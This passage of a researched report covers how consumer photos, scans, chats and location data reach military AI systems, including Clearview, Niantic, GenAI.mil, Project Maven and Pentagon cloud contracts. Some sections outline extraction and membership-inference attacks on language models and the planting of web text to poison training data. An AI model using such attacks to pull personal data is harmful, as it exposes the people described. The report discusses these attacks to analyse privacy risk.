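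By late 2023, Clearview AI's collection had passed 40 billion images. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI tops 40 billion reference images in facial recognition database*, which summarises a Time magazine article, reported that 18 Ukrainian government agencies had used the service and identified more than 230,000 Russian soldiers. Ukraine's deputy interior minister, Leonid Tymchenko, called it the country's "secret weapon". The total doesn't show how many identifications were wrong.

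The US Interior Department, a civilian agency, also has a contract to use facial recognition to search for missing people, crime victims and suspects (Will, 2026, *Interior to use facial recognition AI for missing and murdered persons*).

A deletion order could affect Clearview more than the closure of a website affected MS-Celeb-1M, because Clearview's service is useless without the photos. In its dispute with Britain's privacy regulator over a fine, the company argues that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

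### Pokémon Go and Niantic's positioning model

From 2021, Niantic's mobile game Pokémon Go rewarded players who scanned real locations by filming them with their phones. Players had to opt in and upload each recording, according to the University of Sydney's *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones*. Niantic sold its games business in 2025, and a spin-off, Niantic Spatial, now holds the scans. The Dutch newspaper Trouw first reported that the company had used them to train its AI models.

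Those models support a visual positioning system, which locates a camera by comparing its images with a three-dimensional model of the area. The system can therefore keep working during GPS jamming. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, put the players' contribution at roughly 30 billion scans. That would be more than 37 for each of the 800 million downloads Niantic had reported by 2018, even though scanning was optional. The figure more plausibly counts single images, since one recording contains many.

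In December 2025 Niantic Spatial announced a partnership with Vantor, a defence and intelligence company formerly called Maxar Intelligence. According to DroneXL, Vantor is preparing to put the model trained on scans into drones and other military robots, which it describes as a pipeline from a mobile game to the battlefield. Niantic Spatial denies that Pokémon Go data is training military drones. The deal does not include sharing the game's data with Vantor, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Niantic says Pokémon Go data isn't training military drones*.

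Even if the denial is accurate, Vantor could benefit from the scans without receiving them, because they helped train models that Niantic Spatial still uses. Niantic Spatial's chief technology officer said in the company's announcement that its "Large Geospatial Model" would help the joint system locate itself. If the scans trained that model, as the reporting suggests, the players contributed indirectly to the partnership.

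DroneXL's claim about drones is weaker, because under the partnership aircraft find their position with Vantor's own software, Raptor, and Vantor's 3D data, while Niantic Spatial's model serves users on the ground. The two systems share one set of coordinates, so a drone and a person can exchange locations.

The announcement names no military customer, although Vantor (2025) published it under "Defense & Intelligence" and both companies planned field tests for early 2026. Schenck (2026), in *Have Pokémon Go players been unwittingly helping military drones find their targets?*, writes only that the scans may have helped. The partnership is well documented and the training use is credibly reported, but military use of anything the players supplied remains an inference.

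### How much consumer images matter

Armed forces can also collect their own training images, buy satellite pictures, or make synthetic images. Fokkinga and colleagues compared several mixtures of training images on their 15 vehicle types. They rendered 2,250 simulated images from 3D models and made others with an image generator they had fine-tuned on the same real photos.

| Images used to fine-tune the detector | Score with 8 real photos per vehicle | Score with 24 |
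|---|---|---|
| Real photos only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Simulated images only (no real photos) | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| Generated images only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and simulated | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, generated and simulated | 79.1 | 88.4 |

A detector trained on 120 real photos scored more than twice as high as one trained on 2,250 simulated images. Synthetic images helped most as a supplement when real photos were scarce. They also depend partly on ordinary photos, because the image generator had learned from a large general collection before it was trained on images of tanks.

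Pretraining reduces the amount of paid labelling, but people still have to label footage from the military's own cameras, as they did with drone video for Project Maven. The French and Norwegian test set alone needed 10,683 labels. Liezenga and colleagues recommended investing in more such datasets because existing ones are hard to obtain. Public ones are so scarce that *AutoDetect* (2025) built its own from 1,456 online images of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars.

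Consumer photos are useful but replaceable for training models to analyze overhead images. Siméoni and colleagues' satellite-trained model came within a point of their Instagram-trained one, on average, at classifying images and marking out regions, so a state with enough satellite images and computing power could probably manage without Instagram photos. Everyday photos are attractive because they are plentiful and because companies such as Meta have already paid for the pretraining and released the models.

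Satellites and drones don't usually supply clear portraits with names attached. *Beyond Real Faces* argues that synthetic faces can now train recognition systems as reliably as scraped ones. If so, developers might no longer need scraped datasets such as MegaFace. But identifying a particular soldier still requires a real photo of that soldier, and a social network may be the only place an opposing army can get one.

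## Personal data inside commercial language models

Companies collect text about people to train models in much the same way as they collect photos. Much of the text that language models learn from describes identifiable people. Users can question a model in plain language, so personal details it has stored may appear in its answers.

### How personal data gets in

Developers start with the open web, using ready-made collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and scraping pages themselves. The data they collect includes personal information. King and Saade note that researchers have found US Social Security numbers and material from data breaches in some training sets. The web also contains old personal pages and forum posts, often long forgotten by the people who wrote them.

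Some text is licensed. Google, for example, licenses posts from Reddit, and the people who wrote them are not parties to the agreement.

By some accounts, developers have nearly exhausted publicly available English text, which makes chatbot conversations more valuable to them. According to King and Saade, at least two of the major chatbots whose developers train on chats by default offer no way to opt out. The training can include files users upload, such as photos, voice recordings and documents. Many developers appear to keep chats indefinitely, and they publish little about whether they remove names first.

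People tell chatbots things they would not post publicly. A soldier's husband might ask a chatbot to improve an email that mentions when her unit leaves and where it is going. Under default terms, the chatbot's company could use that email to train its next model.

### What a model keeps

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. Software then adjusts the weights so that the word that actually came next becomes more probable. Training reduces this quantity:

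error = average of −log(probability given to the actual next word)

For most text, a model best reduces its error by learning general patterns such as grammar, because the same patterns help with billions of other sentences. These patterns help little with a phone number. Suppose a web page gives a named person's ten-digit number, and the model predicts it one digit at a time. A model that has learned only what phone numbers look like gives each correct digit a probability of about one in ten, so its chance of producing the whole number is about one in ten billion. The error on that page can fall much further only if the weights encode the number itself. If training raises the probability of each correct digit to 0.9, the chance of producing all ten rises to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Anyone who then types the words that precede the number on the page will get it in about one attempt in three.

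This is why models are more likely to memorise unusual data. They are also more likely to memorise repeated data, as Feldman points out in *The Collection Fallacy*, a 2026 article on US intelligence law.

In an extraction attack, someone sends a model many prompts and searches the answers for memorised text. The attacker needs only ordinary access to the chatbot, according to Khlaaf and colleagues, so a company cannot prevent the attack by keeping the weights secret. A related attack, membership inference, tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership alone can reveal private information, for instance that someone was a patient at a clinic whose data was used for training.

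How often extraction succeeds depends on the model, the attack, the number of attempts and the defences, so no single rate applies to all language models. Developers can add random noise during training, filter the model's answers, or check for leaks before release. Feldman cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers cut leaks of personal information to 0% by intervening in a model's internal features, while keeping more than 99% of its usefulness. That result covers only the attacks they tried, and a new attack might succeed.

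Feldman concludes that a combination of such safeguards makes the risk manageable. Khlaaf and colleagues concluded in 2024 that "no effective approaches exist that reliably prevent personal data exposure". Feldman is mainly concerned with a model disclosing something by accident, whereas Khlaaf and colleagues are thinking of a hostile state. A filter that stops almost every accidental leak may still fail against an opponent who can make a million attempts.

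Language models don't keep a retrievable record of most people. From a single mention on one web page, a model mostly learns general patterns, such as how people describe their jobs or which nicknames go with which names. It is more likely to memorise a specific fact if many pages repeat it, as with public figures, or if the fact is unusual.

Language models also recall facts unreliably. *'Your AI is Your Rifle'*, Poulson's 2024 investigation of leaked Pentagon training material, describes a paper that a language model wrote for a US Army special operations workshop. The paper wrongly attributed Operation Glowing Symphony, a US Cyber Command operation against the Islamic State's media network, to the Israeli military. Even a correct answer about someone doesn't prove that the model memorised their details. King and Saade explain that it may have inferred them from facts about similar people.

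### GenAI.mil and the direction of the data

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial language models to its roughly 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added xAI's Grok and ChatGPT Mil, a custom version of OpenAI's chatbot (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Claude is absent because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over usage restrictions.

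Staff use the portal for tasks such as summarising policy documents, drafting contracts and filling in travel forms. About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official. By September 2026, he said, 1.7 million had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million of them seemed to use it nearly every day. Harper (2026) reported these figures in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. A day later, Graham (2026) reported a figure from another official statement in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. That weekly figure is higher than Mazol's total of 1.7 million, so one of the two was probably out of date, or officials counted users differently.

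The companies treat this data differently from consumers' chats. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI promised that data on the portal would stay in the government environment and not be used to train its public or commercial models. Google Cloud (2025) made a similar promise about Google's "public models". For Gemini for Government, the product the Pentagon uses, Google Cloud also guarantees more broadly that Google does not train its foundation models on customer data.

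Under these terms, a consumer's chat may help a company train a model that soldiers use, but a soldier's prompt on GenAI.mil should not help train the consumer version. The first claim is partly an inference, because it assumes that the government versions are built on the same underlying models as the consumer versions. OpenAI's description of a custom ChatGPT suggests this but does not establish it.

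The promises about "public" or "commercial" models also leave room for a company to train a separate model that only the government uses.

Grok, like ChatGPT Mil, is cleared to handle sensitive unclassified data. That clearance concerns the security of the system holding the data, so it does not determine whether a supplier may train models on what staff type.

Meta's Llama models reach the military differently, because Meta publishes their weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the models on their own machines, so the military's prompts don't need to reach Meta. Scale AI, an American company that prepares training data, made a version called Defense Llama by fine-tuning Llama on military doctrine, the law of war and intelligence guides. Feldman writes that Defense Llama is already in experimental and operational use on classified US networks.

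Outsiders have little way to check how the companies apply their promises. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of documents on the Pentagon's deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI through a lawsuit, but many are heavily redacted. The companies' published promises are good evidence of what they have committed to, but weaker evidence of what happens to the data.

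### Stored data or general ability?

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models link personal data to targeting. They reason that companies train the models on personal information, the models retain some of it, and nobody can reliably remove it. Intelligence staff need this kind of information to find and follow people. They conclude that commercial models can therefore spread surveillance and targeting capabilities to anyone with access to them, including hostile states.

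There is good evidence that companies train models on personal information and that the models retain some of it. It is less clear that the retained information is what makes a model useful for surveillance.

An analyst could use a language model to search purchased phone records even if engineers had removed every name, address and phone number from the model's training text, because the personal data is in the records. A model trained on the uncleaned text might also reproduce someone's address from an old web page, but without the records it could not show where that person went last week.

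Real examples fit this pattern. Poulson found reports on 47 people who had attended a Pentagon-sponsored AI course. A contractor had fed their public social media profiles to ChatGPT and Gemini, which wrote a short autobiography for each person. Poulson noted that an agency could easily do the same to influential people in China. Primer, an American defence contractor, advertised software that would write targeting reports from public material, informants' reports and intercepted communications. Khlaaf and colleagues cite a project in which a face recognition service found web pages about a stranger, and a foundation model then worked out the person's name and job from them. The agents that identified forum users also searched the web for clues.

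| Use | Where the personal information comes from | Would removing personal data from training stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a public chatbot for a soldier's home address | Mostly the weights, if the model memorised it | Yes, unless the model can find it online |
| Profiling people from their social media | Posts supplied by the user | No |
| Naming a stranger from a photo | A face search and current web pages | No |
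| Searching purchased phone records | The purchased dataset | No |
| Writing a targeting report | Intelligence supplied by the user | No |

Personal data stored in a model still matters in some cases. The model may retain a detail after the original web page is gone, and a hostile state could try to extract details about soldiers from a public chatbot.

A model's general abilities also come partly from personal writing. It can guess someone's politics from a post about religion because it has learned from many people's posts. Removing names and addresses from those posts would leave this skill intact. Leaving the posts out of training might weaken it, but would probably also make the model worse at many harmless tasks that depend on understanding how people write.

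Khlaaf and colleagues recommend keeping personal data out of commercial training sets, and suggest that it may be necessary to separate military AI systems from commercial models. They also favor separation because nobody can fully trace where a commercial model's training data came from. An attacker could plant text on the web that developers later collect, and so influence a model that a military relies on. The AI Now Institute reported on its website that Sarah Myers West, its co-director and a co-author of the paper, has also called mixing personal data with military applications too risky.

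The paper acknowledges that a military-only model would still make mistakes and could leak its training data. It also quotes a warning from the Navy's chief information officer that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". The Navy has since adopted GenAI.mil as its preferred AI platform, although the services the Pentagon has described there are mostly for office work.

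Another of the paper's recommendations would limit the purposes for which companies may collect people's data and pass it on for intelligence work. Analysts would then have fewer records to give to a model.

### Has an agency "collected" the data in a model it buys?

US intelligence agencies work under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order from 1981, and under guidelines that the Attorney General approves for each agency. These rules limit how agencies collect and share information about "US persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents, as well as who can see it and how long agencies can keep it.

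Under the Pentagon's version of the rules, information generally counts as collected when an agency receives it. An agency that buys a language model receives weights trained on a large part of the web, including pages about millions of Americans. If receiving the weights counted as collecting those pages, the agency would have to apply its privacy rules to data it can't see.

In November 2024, ODNI issued interim guidance on whether an agency that buys a model has also collected its training data. Feldman, a Yale law student, explains that the purchase does not by itself count as collection. The answer depends on whether the agency can access the data in its original form, directly or by reverse-engineering the model, and on whether it has the authorisation and intent to do so.

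Memorisation makes this test harder to apply. Suppose an agency buys a chatbot that has memorised a woman's home address. If nobody at the agency intends to extract training data, the agency has probably not collected her address. If an analyst then asks where she lives and copies the answer into a report, the agency has probably collected the address under the Pentagon's definition, because it has received and saved the information. The protection starts when the address appears, even though the agency has been able to produce it since the purchase.

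Feldman accepts the guidance on buying models but objects to its treatment of fine-tuning. If an agency fine-tunes a model on information that its guidelines cover, such as reports about Americans, it must follow the rules on querying, keeping and sharing that information. The rules assume a database, and Feldman argues that they do not make sense for a model:

- The Pentagon's rules generally allow agencies to keep unevaluated information about Americans for no more than five years. A database manager can delete an expired report, but engineers have no reliable way to remove its influence from a model without retraining it. The agency might have to discard the whole model.
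- Only people with a need for the information may see it. Applied to a model, this could mean that every user needs permission to see the entire training set, even if the model never repeats any of it.
- Analysts must justify some searches of unevaluated information about Americans. Under the guidance, the same rules may apply to each prompt sent to a fine-tuned model, even when the prompt has nothing to do with a particular person.

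An agency can avoid some of these problems by connecting a model to a separate database. Software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt without changing the model's weights. The privacy rules still apply, but the agency can delete a document or restrict access to it in the usual way. Feldman thinks this may work less well on specialised tasks than fine-tuning does.

Feldman predicts that cautious lawyers will steer agencies towards ready-made commercial models, which they can't fully inspect. A looser reading of the guidance would let agencies decide which rules fit a model, but Feldman doubts that these lawyers would rely on it. Feldman proposes lighter rules for models that pass tests for memorisation and filter personal information from their answers. In this view, the rules should depend on what a user sees, not on what data influenced the model's weights.

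Khlaaf and colleagues would also dislike an outcome that favours commercial models, since they want militaries to consider building their own. But they would probably not welcome Feldman's solution, because they warn that a government could buy citizens' data from brokers and train models on it when it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain that data. On that view, the difficulty of fine-tuning on Americans' records is a useful safeguard.

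The disagreement is partly about whether tests can show that a model will not reveal its training data. If they can, Feldman's proposal would protect people from disclosure while allowing agencies to build better tools, but it would not limit what an agency could do with skills its model learned from that data.

The guidance was due for review every six months, but Feldman found no public revision. It covers the 18 intelligence agencies, including the military's intelligence branches. Most GenAI.mil users work elsewhere in the Pentagon, which this guidance does not govern.

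### Training on classified data

The Pentagon was also discussing secure environments where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data, according to a 2026 MIT Technology Review report summarised by The Decoder, an AI news site. Until then, models could process classified documents but not learn from them. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would need security clearance to see it. The Pentagon planned to test the approach on unclassified data first.

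The report relies on a US defence official and describes a plan under discussion, so it is not evidence that any company has begun such training. The Pentagon has gone further in deploying models, which can run on its classified networks without training on the documents there. In May 2026 it signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI systems on these networks, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026). In September, Mazol said that the Pentagon would put the most advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks and into its most restricted programmes.

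Training commercial models on classified data would create a new security problem. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reproduces a passage from the original report warning that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models. This material would enter late in training, when models are more likely to memorise it. An officer with access to the model might then obtain details from a report they had no permission to read. A separate database can check each person's permissions before releasing a document, but a model has no equivalent check on what its weights contain.

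Consumer data could enter through the same route. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought phone location data, and a classified assessment might describe the movements of someone whose phone appeared in it. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon would include such assessments in training data, but if it did, location data collected by a weather app could end up in the weights of a military model.

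The 2024 guidance would require an intelligence agency to consult its lawyers and its chief AI officer before training a model on reports that contain information about Americans. The five-year limit would also apply, but it covers only information about US persons, so it would not stop a model from keeping details of a foreigner's movements indefinitely.

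## Project Maven and what it takes from the consumer technology industry

GenAI.mil is mostly for office work. Commercial AI reached the Pentagon's targeting staff through Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to count objects in drone video.

### Drone video and the people who labelled it

American drones used against the Islamic State filmed far more than analysts could watch. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Allen (2017) described people counting cars on a screen and typing the totals into spreadsheets. A team working around the clock reviewed only a fraction of one drone's footage.

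Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, set up a team to automate this on 26 April 2017. In his memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (US Department of Defense, 2017), he told the team to label data, obtain algorithms and build them into existing military software in 90-day stages. A demonstration had helped to persuade him. Its organisers had paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. This detail comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, which Kraus reviews in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026).

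Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the team, said it would first look for 38 classes of object. He hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. He also said that AI would not select targets in combat "any time soon".

By December 2017 people had labelled more than 150,000 images one by one to train the detectors, and Allen reported that the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January. The team needed that many because a truck looks different from each height and angle. Cukor considered the work "inherently governmental". Military analysts and engineers cleaned the data, and a labelling company provided services on the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks.

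The Intercept (2019) found from internal emails that in October 2017 Google also gave some overhead images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, a website that splits large jobs into tiny paid tasks. A Figure Eight account executive confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. The company had many workers in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia, and sites of this kind paid as little as a dollar an hour. The same workforce labelled street scenes for driverless cars. Maven therefore drew on the consumer industry's cheap labour from its first months, but the pictures were aerial surveillance, not photos taken by Google's users.

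### What Google supplied, and why it left

Google signed its contract in September 2017. The company gave the Pentagon access to TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, to help recognise objects in drone footage, according to Futurism's *Google Is Helping the Air Force Analyze Drone Footage With AI*. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2018) that the technology "flags images for human review" and was for "non-offensive uses only". Public accounts do not establish whether Google's detectors started from networks pretrained on everyday photos, though such pretraining was already common.

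Google's managers had larger plans. They pitched a tool like Google Earth for a whole city, according to emails that the technology site Gizmodo obtained and Quartz summarised. Users would be able to click on a building to see everything associated with it, and to follow vehicles, people and crowds. The emails do not show that Google built the tool.

The company also played down the contract's value. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, told staff it was worth only $9 million. Emails obtained by The Intercept (2018) showed that Google's sales staff expected $15 million at first, rising to $250 million a year.

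In April 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter saying that the company "should not be in the business of war", and a dozen later resigned (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018). On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019 (*Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, Fortune, 2018, carrying a Bloomberg report). No law or regulator had forced the decision, and her stated reason was that the backlash had been terrible for the company (*Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract*, Boing Boing, 2018).

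Because of the protest, the Pentagon lost Google as a supplier, but it kept the software. Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and another company then maintained them for Maven. They stayed in use until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. Microsoft and Amazon kept working with the Pentagon. Google had also promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but Kraus notes that it dropped the promise less than seven years later. By 2026 it had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

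### How the Maven Smart System works

At first, analysts saw Maven's detections in the video software they already used. In 2018 Cukor asked several organisations, including the data company Palantir, to design a dedicated platform. Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System. From 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, reshaped it for targeting in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

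Suppose a drone films a missile launcher parked beside a road. The video is one of many feeds into Maven, along with radar, satellite pictures, intercepted signals and written reports. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has since grown, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

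A computer vision model detects a launcher and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. The software then shows the launcher on a shared map, alongside friendly forces and anything other feeds have detected nearby. If targeting staff select it as a possible target, the software lists the aircraft or weapons that could strike it and compares them by time, distance and fuel. A strike request then goes up the chain of command for approval. After the strike, staff check the damage on the same screen.

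Palantir more recently added language models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which lets staff ask questions in ordinary English, search documents they have uploaded and request possible courses of action. The model was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon decided to remove in 2026 after the dispute over usage terms.

| Layer | What it does | Publicly named suppliers |
|---|---|---|
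| Data feeds | Bring in video, satellite images, signals and reports | The military's own sensors; Maxar, a satellite company |
| Detection | Marks possible objects in images | National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency; Clarifai; CrowdAI |
| Map and workflow | Combines the feeds and passes a target from analyst to commander | Palantir |
| Language model | Answers questions and suggests courses of action | Anthropic, through Palantir |
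| Computing and networks | Run the software and connect the contractors | Amazon Web Services; Microsoft; ECS Federal |
| Testing | Checks the algorithms as they change | MORSE |

Most of these names come from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a Georgetown University study based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors. The study does not always give the companies' roles, so the table places Maxar, Clarifai, CrowdAI and the two cloud companies by their main business. The list has probably changed since 2024, because ECS Federal, the contractor that managed the others, could add or drop a company within a 90-day cycle. At least 21 companies had taken part.

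### Consumer technology and consumer data

Maven draws heavily on the consumer technology industry. Google supplied programming tools, and Anthropic, which also sells a chatbot to the public, supplied a finished model. The commercial cloud companies that serve the military also serve shops and banks. Maven's managers copied the industry's practice of releasing software early and improving it with its users, and Palantir's engineers worked beside soldiers in exercises and on deployments abroad.

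No public record shows that Maven contains consumers' phone locations, photos, messages or other data.

The closest official hint is in *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave to Congress in May. He wrote that the Maven teams had "satisfied CENTCOM [Central Command] requests for commercial data in under 24 hours" during the war with Iran. He did not explain what the data was. It could have been satellite pictures, the most familiar commercial data in targeting, or phone locations from a broker.

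*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) lists "geolocation data" among Maven's inputs. Palantir staff told Albon about combining navigation data to show commanders where their own units were, which is different from tracking phones. Another possible link to consumer data is Sierra Nevada Corporation, which is on Probasco's list of Maven contractors. X-Mode, the broker that received the prayer app's data, had named the company as a former customer. Sierra Nevada holds many defence contracts, and nothing public connects the broker's data with the company's work on Maven.

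Adding such data to Maven would be technically easy. Palantir's head of defence growth told Albon that the company wanted to be able to connect any new data system the government bought. Special Operations Command, which bought the phone-tracking tool Locate X, also uses Maven. The lack of a public record of Maven using such data is weak reassurance, because the project's budget is classified and it has been exempt from freedom of information requests since soon after the Google protests.

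Consumer data may also have reached Maven indirectly, through the public web pages that Claude learned from. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, compared several companies' models in a speech quoted by CSIS. He said Google's Gemini had advantages "because of their assets with YouTube, Nest Cams", and mentioned robotics. His remark was not about Maven, but it shows a senior official treating a company's consumer products as a reason to want its model. It does not establish that Google trained Gemini on footage from Nest Cams, which are home security cameras.

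### Growth and foreign sales

In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to more than $1 billion. By then, more than 20,000 people were using the system.

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, increased demand for Maven. James Mazol, the Pentagon research official, said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by 22 September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). These figures count accounts or users across the whole department, so we cannot infer from them how many people work on targets. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reported that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. The Marines also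 use it to file routine situation reports.

On 9 March Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. A programme of record has its own line in the Pentagon's budget, and Feinberg wrote that the status would provide stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Maven had depended largely on temporary, experimental funding, which is easier to cut. Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the change as pending.

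A new licence opened Maven to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, from 1 October. Previously only selected units could use it, and only on the military's secret network (Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). About 5,500 Marines used it in the month before an August training event.

NATO bought its own version in spring 2025. *Poland strikes deal with US tech firm for military AI tool* (Jones, 2026) reports that Poland followed on 27 November 2026 with a five-year contract worth about $300 million, and will call its version Saturn. Poland will pay about $60 million a year, compared with $96 million under the American contract of 2024, although the two may cover different services. *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026), written for the website Antiwar.com, which opposes the sale, quotes the Polish defence ministry as saying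 that the software would run on the army's own closed network and that Palantir would have no access to the data, the encryption keys or the system from outside. If the ministry is right, Palantir cannot copy Polish data, but the arrangement does not restrict which data the Polish army loads into the system.

### Speed, errors and the argument over them

The best-known measurement of Maven comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises, where about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco does not describe how the comparison was scored, and an exercise has no enemy trying to mislead the sensors. Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people divided those decisions among themselves, with one person handling each, they would have 72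 seconds per decision.

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what was possible before, according to CSIS. Stanley later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. An anonymous official told Manson that language models had made targeting another five times faster. These claims come from people who run or use the system, and all concern speed or volume.

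There is less published evidence about errors, and it is older. Allen reported in 2017 that Maven's first users were praising it strongly. Manson later reported that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, and that more than half of its detections were wrong even after improvements. Her account probably deserves more weight because she had years of hindsight and hundreds of interviews. She also describes a raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

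The detectors have improved since then, but soldiers told Probasco's team that accuracy still fell when the weather changed, and that they sometimes switched algorithms off. Tom's Hardware reports a 25% figure for errors in AI-assisted targeting under variable conditions, which it attributes to CSIS. It does not explain what the percentage counts, so the figure cannot be used as Maven's error rate.

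Supporters expect better detection to save lives. One member of the Maven team argued that ten civilians killed by an American drone in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Google's withdrawal had not delayed the project. The strike did not involve Maven, and nobody can test what the software would have shown. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract told Manson that people who make this claim "don't really specify how".

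Critics worry about what happens to human approval at this speed. One officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Weeks lists an elementary school in Minab, where a strike killed at least 120 children, among the targets Maven generated in Iran. The article gives no evidence that the software proposed the school, and the Pentagon has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike. Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, announced that Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. The plan covered intelligence reports, and a person would still have to approve any strike based on them.

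The two sides could agree on every published number and still disagree about the total harm to civilians, because it depends on an error rate that the Pentagon has not disclosed. If one target in a hundred were wrong, 13,000 targets would include 130 mistakes. A system that struck ten times as many targets would have to make errors a tenth as often to keep the number of mistakes the same.

In his memo, Feinberg promises rigorous testing standards once Maven becomes a programme of record, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties institute, warns that adopting military AI without oversight could lead to deaths. It also found that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office and closed its centre for protecting civilians.

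## Cloud contracts and military data on commercial servers

Amazon and Microsoft, both contractors on Maven, also rent out computers, so data that soldiers or spies collect can end up on commercial servers.

### What a military rents

A cloud contract can cover storage, computing power, tools for building software, and finished applications. Providers also sell ready-made AI services that turn speech into text, translate it, or recognise objects and faces in pictures. The customer sends a file and gets a result back without training a model.

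Suppose an intelligence unit has recorded a million phone calls in a language that few of its analysts speak. It uploads the audio to a cloud provider, where one service transcribes it and another translates the text. An analyst can then search for a name and find every call that mentions it. The provider doesn't have to write surveillance software, because a call centre would use the same services to study customers' complaints.

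Providers encrypt, or scramble, stored files so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can read them. The provider usually creates and keeps the key, so its systems can unscramble the files, and only contracts and internal controls stop its staff from reading them. A customer can also manage its own key inside the provider's system and withdraw it at any time.

The strictest option is for a military to encrypt files before uploading them and keep the key to itself. The provider then can't read the files, but it also can't transcribe recordings, because speech services need unencrypted audio. A military that wants ready-made AI services therefore usually gives up some of the protection that its own keys would offer. Some providers process customers' data in a sealed part of the processor, designed to keep out even the provider's own staff. Microsoft has not specified in its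 public statements about its work for Israel who held the keys.

| Information | Can the provider usually see it? |
|---|---|
| Which services an account uses | Yes, because it bills for them |
| How much data the customer stores, and in which country | Yes |
| What the files contain | Depends on the keys, and the provider may have promised not to look |
| What the customer does with the results | No |

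A provider often can't tell what its service is used for, because an officer can copy a translated call into a targeting system on the army's own network, which the provider can't see. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it could not see software that customers run on their own servers, or the Israeli defence ministry's work on other companies' clouds.

### The Pentagon's joint cloud contract

The Pentagon's main cloud contract is the Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability (JWCC). In December 2022, after a legal battle forced it to start over, the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share a contract worth up to $9 billion. The four companies compete for each order. Copp and O'Brien (2022) reported that the cloud network would give the military access to unclassified, secret and top-secret data.

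The Pentagon has spent much less than the ceiling. An official said orders had exceeded $3 billion by August 2025, according to DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site. A year later the Pentagon had committed only about $1 billion, 55% of it to Amazon and 28% to Microsoft, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026). The figures probably differ because orders can run for years and the Pentagon commits the money in stages.

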